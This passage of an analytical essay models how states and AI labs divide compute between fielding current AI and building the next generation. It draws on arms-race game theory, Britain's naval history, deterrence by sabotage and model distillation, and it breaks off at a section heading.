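They are also a poor guide to how a whole country divides its compute. Epoch AI notes that the top labs do not use much of the world's AI compute, and many of the other chips presumably run existing models. Z.ai's tiny share for customers also understates how much its models are fielded, because other people run its open-weight models on their own chips. A country's fielding share is therefore probably higher than those of its leading labs.

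### What revenue returns to research

Fielding can appear to earn several times what it costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter at nearly $10 billion. If paying customers still accounted for at most 27 percent of that spending, the compute for serving them cost less than $3 billion. Taken at face value, these figures would make *c* larger than 1, and Anthropic should stop using its chips for research and sell all their output.

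A lab has good reasons not to move all its compute to serving customers. Customers pay for the quality of the model as well as for the chips that run it, and that quality comes from earlier building, so a lab that stopped building would soon have a worse product to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. Revenue also has to cover staff and other costs, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter.

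Another reason is that the next chip earns less than the average one. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that put the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens just above one, so a 10 percent price cut raises sales by only a little more than 10 percent and hardly increases revenue. A single lab can sell more without cutting its price if customers are already waiting. This is probably true of Anthropic, which says that demand for compute has usually exceeded what it had. But if every lab in a country sold more, the price would fall.

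Money may not limit research, either. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts, long before using it, so an extra billion dollars from customers this month does little for this month's research. Over several years, revenue matters much more, because a lab without it would struggle to pay for those commitments.

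Gan infers from the filing that Anthropic turns away paying work to keep compute for research, so it must value that research more than the fees it gives up. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. In the formula's terms, Anthropic acts like a lab with a high *W*.

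A state should count less of this revenue than a lab does. When an American bank pays an American lab, the lab has more money for research, but the country's total is unchanged. The country gains if the AI makes the bank more productive, or if the customer is foreign. The same applies to deals between labs. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX says that Anthropic will pay it $1.25 billion a month for compute in its Colossus data centers, one of which was also training SpaceX's own model, Grok 5. The deal gives SpaceX money to spend on building, but the United States has no more chips than before.

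A government could tax the bank and fund the research directly. Revenue from customers still helps, because investors and companies then pay for building without a vote or a government budget. This may matter a good deal to a government that cannot easily raise taxes or borrow.

### When the same agents can do research

Labs use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, for building as well as fielding, so the chips that run them can serve either purpose. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute can thus run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. This gain may change the best split in the one-state model because agents also help with building. If they were useful only for fielding, the best split would stay the same, because fielding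 would become 1.8 times as productive at every value of *f*.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who kept several coding agents running at once, wrote code faster and ran more experiments. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures because research has many other bottlenecks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports that growth rate for the researchers' recent use, valued at the prices customers pay.

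OpenAI's November follow-up of the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October the agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75 percent of the time at writing the complex code that runs models for users. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of agents a day.

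This evidence can support either fielding or building. Customers who pay for coding agents help a lab find the agents' faults, which gives researchers better agents and makes *c* larger. But a chip that runs an agent for a customer could be running one for a researcher instead. The more useful agents become in research, the more building a lab gives up with each chip it uses to serve customers. OpenAI's figures mainly support this second point, because they show how much researchers use agents but not how much serving customers improved the agents.

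AI research can probably use only a limited number of agents, because the experiments they design also need chips. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. AI research is unlikely to need that many. A state that has more agents than its researchers can use gives up little by fielding the rest.

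### Whether military use helps as much

Military fielding probably brings in less money for research than commercial fielding does. Armed forces pay for AI with tax money, so the state gains no money from their purchases. They have also used little AI so far, even for Maven, a busy targeting system, so they are a small market for the labs.

Secrecy reduces the return further. A lab can study how its coding agent fails at thousands of companies, subject to their privacy terms, and use what it learns to train the next model. An air force is much less likely to let engineers without clearances see why a model chose the wrong target. If a classified network has its own chips, the lab also can't let researchers use them when they are idle.

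Even the lessons that get back to a lab may be of limited use. Footage from the front can train a drone to recognize a tank, but it does little for a model that writes code or designs experiments. But military cyber operations test the same skills in finding software flaws that commercial models need, and success in war can persuade a government to pay for more building. Public evidence is thin, so assigning a low *c* to military use is a judgment.

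Suppose *c* is 0.5 for commercial fielding and zero for military fielding. A chip used by the army then takes twice as much away from research as one used by a company. This hardly affects the total while military use is small. If military use grew to half of all fielding, the average *c* would fall to 0.25, and the best fielding share for a state with a *W* of 3 would drop from 50 to 33 percent.

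## When does a rival's fielding force a state to match it?

The basic arms contest had two rivals but only one period, and the one-state model had two periods but no rival. A two-period contest combines them. States A and B have equal budgets. A fields a share *a* of its budget and builds with the rest, while B fields a share *b*. They divide a prize worth 1 now in proportion to what each has fielded, and a prize worth *W* later in proportion to what each has built. A's payoff is

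*a* / (*a* + *b*) + *W* × (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a* − *b*).

If A moves a little from building to fielding, the first term rises at a rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*)² and the second falls at a rate of *W*(1 − *b*)/(2 − *a* − *b*)². A's best response makes the two rates equal, which gives

*a* = 2/(1 + *R*) − *b*, where *R* = √(*W*(1 − *b*)/*b*).

In equilibrium each state fields 1/(1 + *W*), the same amount it would field without a rival. The table shows A's best response when *W* is 3, which makes the two prizes together worth 4. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrations, not estimates for any real country.

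| B's fielding share | A's best fielding share | A's part of the present prize | A's part of the later prize | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 23% | 32% | 61% | 2.13 |
| 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 37% | 29% | 86% | 2.88 |

When B doubles its fielding from 25 to 50 percent, A should field about the same amount or slightly less. A is better off than before, because B now puts less into competing for the larger, later prize. If A also fielded 50 percent, its payoff would be 2 instead of 2.13. A fields more in the last row only because B builds so little that A can win most of the later prize and still have resources left for fielding.

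A might match its rival more closely if a small advantage in effort won a much larger share of the prize. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer 1989) compares contest functions that differ in this respect. In the basic contest, a side with 1.5 times its rival's effort gets 60 percent of the prize when the exponent *m* is 1, 69 percent when it is 2 and 77 percent when it is 3. Lanchester's 1916 equations for battles are the extreme case, in which the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins.

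But a more decisive contest can give A even less reason to match. If *m* is 2 in both periods and B fields 50 percent, A does best to field nothing. It then loses the whole present prize but wins 80 percent of the later one, for a payoff of 2.4, whereas matching B would again give it 2. In the model, losing the present contest does not reduce A's chances in the later one, but a state at risk of attack cannot count on that.

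### When falling behind can be fatal

Suppose instead that there is an overmatch threshold of 1.5. If B's fielded strength is more than 1.5 times A's, B can coerce A into stopping its work on the next generation or destroy the data centers where A does that work. A then gets nothing from the later contest, however much it has built.

To stay safe, A must field at least *b*/1.5, or two thirds as much as B. When B fields 25 percent, A needs only 17 percent and already fields more. Once B passes about 37 percent, A must field more than it would otherwise choose. When B fields 50 percent, A must field 33 percent instead of 23 percent, and when B fields 90 percent, A must field 60 percent instead of 37 percent.

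Even if A doubts that overmatch would be fatal, it should match if the chance is large enough to justify the small loss in payoff. With B at 50 percent, moving from 23 to 33 percent lowers A's payoff by about 0.02, while staying at 23 percent risks the 1.82 A expects from the later contest. A should therefore match if the chance that overmatch proves fatal is above 0.02/1.82, or about 1 percent. With B at 90 percent, matching lowers A's payoff by 0.08 and the amount at risk is 2.59, so the chance has to be above about 3 percent.

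These percentages are low because, as in the one-state model, small departures from the best split do little harm. They would be higher if overmatch did less damage. If A would lose only a fifth of its later payoff, the chance of overmatch would have to be about five times as high, roughly 5 percent with B at 50 percent and 16 percent with B at 90 percent.

The calculation also assumes that A's extra fielding strengthens A in the area where B threatens it. Using more chips for customer service, for example, would not protect A's data centers. Military fielding that uses as few chips as Maven did is more likely to be limited by a shortage of trained crews, engineers and weapons than by a shortage of compute.

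### When one state is poorer

Now suppose A has half of B's budget. A still needs the same fielded strength, so it has to spend twice the share of its budget on fielding. Matching is the better choice when the chance of a fatal overmatch is above the figure in the last column, with *W* still at 3.

| B's fielding share | Share A must field | Chance that justifies matching |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | about 1% |
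| 50% | 67% | about 26% |
| 75% | 100% | about 96% |

In the first row, B fields only the 25 percent it would choose if there were no threshold. A would also choose 25 percent, but it has to field a third of its budget to be safe. A richer state can therefore pressure its rival without intending to.

In the last row, A can avoid overmatch only by fielding everything it has, which leaves it nothing to compete with for the later prize. Past 75 percent, it cannot match B. Long before that point, a poorer state usually does better to accept the risk and keep building, or to look for protection other than matching.

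Fearon finds a similar pattern in the model in which arms accumulate, again with a threshold of 1.5. When arming is cheap and both states are patient, matching works for a state that is slightly behind, but it has to begin early. If one state has five units and the other four, the stronger cannot win yet but could after adding one more. The weaker state then almost certainly builds, the stronger almost certainly does not, and the gap closes. If the weaker state has only three units, the stronger can already win, and the weaker probably gives up building because by the time it has caught up a little, the stronger may have moved further ahead.

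### How quickly a state can respond

If both states field 25 percent, neither is currently in danger. But suppose B suddenly raises its share to 50 percent. If A fails to respond in time, B wins two thirds of the present prize and all of the later one, for a payoff of 3.67. If A moves to 33 percent in time, B gets only 1.89, less than the 2 it had before. B therefore gains on average from raising its share if the chance that A responds too late is above about 6 percent.

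A does not have to match B in advance if B knows that A can match quickly. As in Fearon's model, how much A needs to have fielded beforehand depends on how much B can add before A responds. With a threshold ratio of 1.5, two equal states are safe if each has fielded at least twice as much as the other can add before it responds. When both field 25 percent, each can tolerate a surprise increase of 12.5 percentage points. If surprise increases of 20 points are possible, both have to field at least 40 percent.

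A high future weight makes this problem worse. States that expect more from the next generation of AI field less in the meantime, so a smaller surprise is enough for overmatch. With a *W* of 9, both states would like to field only 10 percent, and a surprise of just over 5 points is enough, compared with more than 25 points when *W* is 1 and both field 50 percent.

The two sides may also need very different amounts of time to field AI. A state can move chips to a different use within days, but it needs much longer to teach its army to use AI and to connect thousands of sensors to a model. A gap that would take A two years to close is a strong reason to match now, while one it could close in a week is not. The reason is stronger if B's fielding is also slow to reverse, because A then cannot hope that the threat will pass on its own. A could shorten its response time by training crews and building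 the data links early while leaving most of its chips on research.

Secrecy gives B more time before its rival reacts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an arrangement to go slowly. Military networks are hard to see into, so they give a state the same opportunity.

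### When the rival's intentions are unclear

In the two-period contest, everything B fields counts as strength that B might use against A. But an actual rival may have moved half its chips to hospitals and software firms. A has to guess how much of the fielding is military and what B intends to do with it. When a 1 percent chance of disaster is enough to justify matching, even slight suspicion can lead A to match.

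*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed how such suspicion can make two peaceful states arm. In its model, each state knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. Nearly all states would prefer that neither armed, but a few would arm whatever the other did. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) has a simpler version of the model that is easy to follow with numbers.

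Suppose that two states each choose whether to field more AI. Doing so sets back a state's work on the next generation by an amount between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If only one state fields more, it gains 5 minus its setback, and the other loses 110.

States with a cost below 5 field whatever their rival does, and they make up 5 percent of all states. A state with a cost of 8 would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. But there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is one of these hostile states, so fielding avoids an expected loss of 5.5. Fielding also has a 95 percent chance of gaining the state 5, which is worth 4.75. The total expected benefit of 10.25 exceeds the cost of 8, so the state fields.

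Every other state with a cost below 10.25 also fields. Each state must then expect its rival to field with a chance of about 10 percent instead of 5, so states with costs up to 15.8 field as well. At the next step, states with costs up to 21.6 field. After 14 steps every state fields, including one with a cost of 100. Two states with a cost of 100 would each end up with −100, although each would have had 0 if both had held back.

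The result is sensitive to how much a state loses when it is taken by surprise. If the loss is 80 instead of 110, fear stops spreading once 20 percent of states have fielded current AI. Measures that make a surprise less damaging can therefore prevent a lot of matching, even if they do nothing about the hostile states.

The fear also stops spreading if states with low costs are rare enough. For it to reach every state however rare the hostile ones are, the chance that the rival's cost is below any given level, multiplied by the loss from not fielding when the rival does, must be at least as large as that level. This condition holds when every cost is equally likely and the loss is larger than the highest cost, but not when both sides know that nearly all states have a high cost of fielding. No such spiral can start if both sides know one state's preferences. China could therefore calm American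 fears by making its reasons for fielding plain, and the United States could do the same for China.

Talking can help prevent an arms race, even though every state has a reason to sound peaceful so that its rival will hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both the most hostile and the most peaceful states say they are doves. States in between say they are hawks, because they mainly want to learn what their rival will do and match it. Two states that both claim to be doves then usually hold back, since the states most easily frightened into arming have called themselves hawks. If truly hostile states are rare enough, this lowers the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, but if they are common, no message is reassuring. One of the paper's examples of a false dove is Hitler, who did not intend to keep the naval agreement that Germany signed with Britain in 1935.

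A show of strength can also make a rival back down. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström 2009) compares what a state suffers when both sides act aggressively with what it suffers when only the other side does. If being the only peaceful side is worse, each state wants to match the other's aggression. If a clash between two aggressive sides is worse, as when two armies enter the same disputed territory, a state that expects aggression prefers to give way. Two fleets of autonomous warships around one island might create the same incentive to give way. In the smooth two-period contest, A also gave way slightly, fielding a little less when B went from 25 to 50 percent. Adding the overmatch threshold turned it into a contest that rewards matching.

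Matching can also make the rival harder to reassure. In Fearon's 2018 model, spending on deterrence makes peace less valuable to a state, so its rival needs more arms to deter it. The rival's spending likewise makes the rival harder to deter.

The United States may have particular trouble reassuring its rivals because it is ahead. They fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling," in which Washington would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival with that fear has to judge what the United States will want to do with systems it has not yet built, and inspecting today's systems cannot fully settle that.

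### Whether AI can give one side a decisive lead

All of this depends on a rival being able to turn an advantage in AI into power over the other state, and many writers doubt that it can. The main objection in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) is that knowledge about AI leaks too quickly for any lead to last. A leader's advances spread to its rival, a process called *diffusion*, through publication, copying, theft and the movement of staff. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic found that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

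Even a well-kept secret can leak in part. OpenAI said little about how it had made o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But its release showed that the approach worked, so other labs knew where to put their effort, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. (A leader might respond by keeping its best systems out of sight, which has costs of its own.)

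*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the same case with data on resources. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with $9.3 billion for China. It still had not gained a durable lead in capability.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models diffusion through leaks as closing a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. Suppose that fraction is 10 percent, and that the leader's own research adds 2 points a month more than the follower's. The gap then settles at 20 points, where leaks close 2 points a month and offset the leader's extra progress. Faster leaks make the gap smaller but do not eliminate it. This fits the record since 2023 fairly well, as Chinese models have stayed some months behind without catching up or falling out of reach.

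The gap keeps growing only if the leader's advantage in speed keeps growing too. People who expect a decisive lead think this would happen if AI took over AI research, because a better model would produce the next one sooner and a small lead would compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in that case, because it could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. In Gan's scenario, too, progress speeds up so much that a follower that stayed six months behind would end up much weaker than the leader.

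Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish and that chips, factories and electricity will become the limits. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. They also expect a follower to speed up in the same way once its own systems can improve themselves. That would not help a follower that the leader had already disarmed, so the disagreement depends on how much a leader could do in the months before the follower's systems reach that point.

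A lead in AI would probably give a state much less than complete victory. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that some AI could give a superpower control over the world's future from the claim that the United States could get such an AI soon enough to justify the effort. The second claim is much harder to support. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, and its advantage over China is much smaller.

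But matching a rival can be worthwhile even if the rival's lead would not last or give it control over the world. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, agree with Arbel and Tokson that the race has no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that each side has to avoid falling behind at any point, because even a temporary gap could tempt the other to attack. They worry that Chinese leaders might see a brief advantage as their last good chance to take Taiwan. Japan's leaders reasoned somewhat like this in 1941, when they expected to become more dependent on the United States the longer they waited.

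If this is right, the danger remains despite leaks, and leaks could make it more urgent, because a state that expects to lose its lead within months has to use it soon or not at all. But leaks do remove the hope of a permanent victory. To win permanently, a state would have to disable its rival while it was still ahead, and Arbel and Tokson rightly point out that few people who talk of winning the race say so.

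Leaks also help a rival catch up in building AI more than in fielding it. A lab can copy a method from another country's paper or train on the outputs of that country's models, but it can't copy thousands of drones or an army's experience of using them. Arbel and Tokson, who argue that knowledge usually leaks, make exceptions for stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where industrial capacity and practical know-how have kept leads in place for decades. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites the view that military strength mainly depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If so, a better model alone is unlikely to give the United States or China overmatch against the other. A large advantage in fielded weapons that use an adequate model could more plausibly do so, and the other side would take longer to match it.

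### Defense and deterrence

A state can also protect itself by raising the overmatch threshold, so that its rival needs a larger advantage. The table shows the effect in the two-period contest when *W* is 3 and the budgets are equal.

| Overmatch threshold | B's fielding share at which A has to start matching |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 37% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | never |

When the threshold is 3, A's ordinary best response always meets it. A can then keep most of its resources in building the next generation, however much B fields.

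Some ways of raising the threshold need little AI. A power company that can run its grid by hand is harder to coerce with a cyberattack, and a state with data centers in many places loses less when one is destroyed. Other ways, such as finding and repairing software flaws, use the same models that an attacker would. This defensive use is still fielding, and A may have to do more of it when B fields more. But it threatens B less than more weapons would, at least if B can tell the difference.

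Nuclear weapons are the most important protection that either country has. However far one falls behind in AI, the other cannot safely destroy it while it can still strike back. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not connected to networks or easy to disrupt by cyberattack. For these two countries, the chance that overmatch in today's AI would be fatal is therefore probably small, but nobody knows whether it is as low as 1 percent, the threshold at which the answer in the model changes.

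However, nuclear weapons may not deter every attack that AI makes possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could use cyberweapons or advanced drones to subdue a rival without upsetting the nuclear balance. Nuclear weapons do not clearly deter this, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a disabled power grid. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome the nuclear balance itself, perhaps because AI had made missile defense reliable or made submarines and mobile missile launchers easy to find. That would take technology neither country is known to have, so it is a reason to worry more about a rival building the next generation of AI than about it fielding current AI.

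### Threatening to stop the rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose another response to a rival close to dominance. A state would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed likely to give its rival control over everyone else, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' situation. Each state would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt.

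This appeals to a state that is falling behind. In the two-period contest, when A matches B's fielding, it builds less and so wins less of the later prize. If A could credibly prevent B from taking most of that prize, A would lose less by fielding more now or building more slowly.

But deterrence of this kind is hard to set up. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it needs clear red lines that the other side can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. AI projects also have to be secure enough that criminals and terrorists cannot steal a model, yet open enough that rival states can spy on them and sabotage them. A state may have to repeat the sabotage as the other side recovers.

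A red line is especially hard to draw in AI because progress is gradual and most research also serves civilian purposes. A country that waited for proof of a bid for dominance might act too late, but acting on suspicion might mean attacking an ordinary commercial project. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s when, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. To reduce the risk of miscalculation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, keep data centers away from cities and let each other see more of what goes on inside them.

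*Against racing to AGI* treats the same threats as a danger of racing, since a country afraid of being left behind might go beyond sabotage to missile strikes. Both views can be right, because such threats could discourage a bid for dominance and still lead to war if one side misread the other. That risk makes them a poor substitute for matching a rival that has only fielded more of today's AI, but they are a more serious option when the rival is close to something that would make matching impossible.

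Sabotage also works better against building than against fielding. A large training run depends on a few big sites, whereas fielded models may be running in thousands of offices, vehicles and drones. A threat to stop the next generation of AI could push both states toward fielding the current one. If there is an even chance that sabotage will prevent the later contest, the future weight falls from 3 to 1.5, and the share each state fields in equilibrium rises from 25 to 40 percent.

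## When does it pay to hold back, or to skip a generation?

In the models so far, a state fields less so that it has more left for building the next generation. A leader may also hold back because its rival can copy whatever it fields. In *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, Blanken and Lepore (2011) work out when the risk of copying is enough to justify holding back.

### What a leader gives away by fielding its best

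In the model, technology improves by a fixed factor every period, and each state chooses how much of its technology to field. Suppose the factor is 1.2, the leader's technology is at 2 and the follower's is at 1. Next period the leader will have 2.4, whatever it fields now. The follower will have 1.2 from its own work or the level the leader fielded, whichever is higher.

| Leader fields now | Leader's share now | Technology next period | Leader's share next period |
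|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (everything) | 67% | 2.4 against 2 | 55% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 2.4 against 1.2 | 67% |

The shares come from the basic contest function and assume that the leader fields everything in the next period. A leader that fields only 1.2 now shows the follower only what the follower could have made by then anyway. It gives up 12 percentage points now and gets 12 points later. In this example a leader can use its full lead only once, so it has to decide when the lead is worth most.

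Blanken and Lepore prove that a leader that cares enough about the future keeps improving its technology but fields less than its best. It holds back because of what its rival might learn from seeing its best technology at work, not because its budget is limited. Even a state with more chips than it could use would have to consider this.

The faster progress is, the less the leader needs to hold back. If the factor is 1.5 instead of 1.2, the follower will reach 1.5 on its own, so the leader can field that much without helping the follower. If the factor is 2, the follower will reach the leader's present level in one period without copying, so the leader may as well field everything.

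Held-back technology is most valuable to a state that can field it quickly when a war starts. Suppose war has a 5 percent chance of starting each year, and a year of war matters 20 times as much as a year of peace. The leader values each year 5 percent less than the one before. The table shows the value of saving the lead for a war divided by the value of using it now, in peacetime, so holding back is better when the number is above 1.

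| Situation | Value of saving the lead, relative to using it now |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 9.7 |
| The leader counts each year half as much as the one before | 0.95 |
| Only a tenth of the advantage reaches the forces in time | 0.97 |
| The secret has an even chance of getting out each year | 0.87 |

In the starting case, saving the lead is almost ten times as valuable as using it at once. But impatience, slow factories or poor security can each make using it at once the better choice. A leader also cannot hold back so far that its rival's fielded strength passes the overmatch threshold.

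### Britain's navy

Blanken and Lepore test the model on nineteenth-century Britain, which had the world's largest navy and so the most to lose if a new kind of warship made existing ones obsolete. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who oversaw the navy's ship design, advised against introducing any costly new type until a foreign power forced Britain to. France began building the armored ship *Gloire* that year. Britain responded with the larger and faster HMS *Warrior*, which entered service in 1861.

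Blanken and Lepore find that Britain held back in this way from 1856 to 1898. It let others go first and relied on its shipyards, the best in the world, to overtake them. In their account, Britain stopped holding back when Germany began to build a fleet that could threaten it at home, which made near-term strength more urgent. Britain then fielded submarines and, in 1906, HMS *Dreadnought*, a turbine-driven battleship whose main guns were all the same large size.

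The aftermath of *Dreadnought* fits the model well. Germany had not considered a design with more than four 11-inch guns until it heard about the ship, and it then began building its own dreadnoughts. Britain never lost its lead, although 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, notes that critics have blamed Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, for throwing away Britain's advantage in older battleships. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17.

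It is less clear whether Britain built the ship because of Germany, and naval historians have disagreed about this for decades, as Ross describes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*. Arthur Marder, who wrote what was long the standard account, thought that Fisher was preparing for Germany. Jon Sumida later put more weight on a shortage of money, and Charles Fairbanks on the need to protect trade from fast French cruisers. The navy's 1905–06 budget provided for four armored cruisers and only one battleship, which is odd if the aim was to outbuild the German battle fleet. Ross suggests that Fisher may have wanted *Dreadnought* partly to prove that turbines worked in a large ship.

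Fisher may also have hoped that finishing the ship very quickly would stun rivals into hesitating over their own programs. This reverses Blanken and Lepore's reasoning, because the leader must show its best work instead of hiding it. If he did hope for this, Germany did not respond as he wanted.

Ross disagrees with another historian, John Brooks, who thinks Britain should have stuck to its old policy and waited. Britain's position in early 1905 was strong and improving, and only the United States was working, rather slowly, toward a small battleship of the same kind. But the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had published a plan for such a ship in 1903, and an American naval officer had proposed another the same year. Britain could have delayed the new type by holding back, but probably not prevented it.

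The dates make British submarines a poor example of holding back. In April 1900 the navy's political head, Viscount Goschen, told Parliament that submarines would mainly suit countries on the defensive and that Britain should look for other ways to counter them. That December the navy secretly ordered five. France was then the rival with an ambitious submarine program, while Germany did not order its first submarine until 1905.

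The secrecy does fit the model. According to the bookseller Menrva Books, a volume of Admiralty documents shows that the navy placed this order while it was still publicly doing "nothing to justify or encourage" submarine building by rivals. But the secret lasted only until the following March, when the navy published its budget. Britain also had no lead in submarines to protect, since the five boats were an American design. It was trying to discourage a weapon that would help weaker navies against its battleships.

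Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, warn against basing the history of this period on Fisher's statements, because he was good at telling different audiences different things. They prefer to study what the navy did. That is sound advice, but it helps less in explaining why a navy chose not to build something. A navy that doesn't build submarines may be protecting its position, or it may doubt that they work. There was good reason for doubt in 1900, when the French submarine *Narval* needed at least 15 minutes to dive.

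The British record is therefore better evidence that a leader with fast shipyards can go second without losing its lead than that Britain went second because it feared being copied. It also shows that the leader can stay ahead after its rival starts copying, if it is willing to pay for a new race.

### How a laggard responds to a breakthrough

A state that is behind has to decide how much effort to put into catching up. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) models two states competing to develop better weapons. One of its examples is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American plan for a missile shield that could have made much of the Soviet nuclear force useless. In the model, a state sharply increases its research effort when its rival makes a breakthrough and reduces it after catching up.

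Koubi finds that this pattern fits the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The best-known jump came after the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. The next year, the United States set up two research agencies, NASA and the forerunner of DARPA. However, one race between two countries is a small test, and both had other reasons to raise or lower their spending.

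How hard a state should try depends on how much it gains at each step. Suppose being behind is worth −2, being level 0 and being ahead 1. A state that is behind gains 2 by catching up, while a level state gains only 1 by pulling ahead, so the state that is behind should try harder. But if being behind is worth −1 and being ahead 2, states should try hardest when they are level.

Koubi's earlier model is closer to the second case. In *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi 1998), countries spend the most on weapons research when they are level. The leader outspends the laggard, and both spend more as the laggard catches up. The 1999 result is probably the better guide for two states that fear being dominated more than they hope to dominate. That result also assumes the laggard still has a chance. In Fearon's model, a state that has fallen too far behind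 usually stops building.

Koubi says that the 1999 model leaves out how a state divides its money between research and production. In the model, the laggard can spend more or less on the next weapon, but it cannot compensate in the meantime by fielding more of its current ones. For AI, the model can indicate when a laggard will want to spend more on building the next generation, but not whether the resources should come from fielding or from elsewhere in the budget.

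If seeing a breakthrough makes the rival work harder, the leader has another reason to hide it. Germany could read about *Dreadnought* in the newspapers, and anyone with a shortwave radio could pick up Sputnik's signal.

### What a rival can copy from a fielded model

A lab can copy much of what a released AI model does by distillation, which means training its own model on the released model's answers, whereas a rival that wanted to copy a battleship had to spend years building one. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Elbaum argues that limits on chip exports cannot preserve the American lead by themselves, because distillation needs far less data and compute than training from scratch.

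Elbaum cites a 2023 experiment in which Stanford researchers spent $600 on distillation, training Meta's Llama further on another model's answers. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as one that had cost far more. Elbaum compares the $600 with the $82,000 cost of training Llama, but the $600 covered only the last step. Distillation is cheap for a lab that already has a good model of its own, and it does much less for a lab without one.

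How much a rival can copy depends on how a state fields its AI. If a model is open-weight, anyone can copy all of it. If the state sells access over the internet, rivals can collect the model's answers. A rival can learn much less from a model on a closed military network unless the rival has a spy there. An intelligence agency can use its best model every day without showing it to anyone, which a navy could not do with a new battleship.

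A state that fears copying should therefore restrict public access first and military use last. Elbaum proposes something like this for the United States. The Pentagon would station staff inside the leading labs to learn what the next models can do. The armed forces would get any breakthrough model some time before the public and adapt it with fresh data from the field.

That head start would be useful only if the armed forces could use the model before its public release. Two months of exclusive access would be valuable to a cyber unit that can switch models in an afternoon, but of very little use to an army that needs a year to train its crews and connect its sensors. The lab would also lose two months of public sales that would have helped fund the next generation.

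The benefit of withholding a model altogether is easy to overestimate. If a rival could match the model six months after release by copying it, or in nine months without any help, the leader gains at most three months by never releasing it. Three months is also the difference between the present gap of about six months and Ahmed's forecast of up to nine, but that forecast depends on tighter export controls as well as less distillation. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese labs would progress without American models to learn from.

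A leader that wants to keep its lead has a reason to prevent rivals from distilling its models, even if distillation is fair. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's complaints about Chinese labs consider distillation a normal part of AI development. They also argue that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, is in a poor position to object.

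In *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* (2017), Blanken, one of the 2011 model's two authors, urged the US military to develop new technology more slowly to avoid helping dangerous rivals rise. This advice suits AI poorly. In the 2011 model, a leader that fields less keeps all of its technical progress. A leader that slows its research, however, permanently loses some of that progress, and a rival that does not depend on copying will use the time to catch up.

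### Stronger models kept inside the labs

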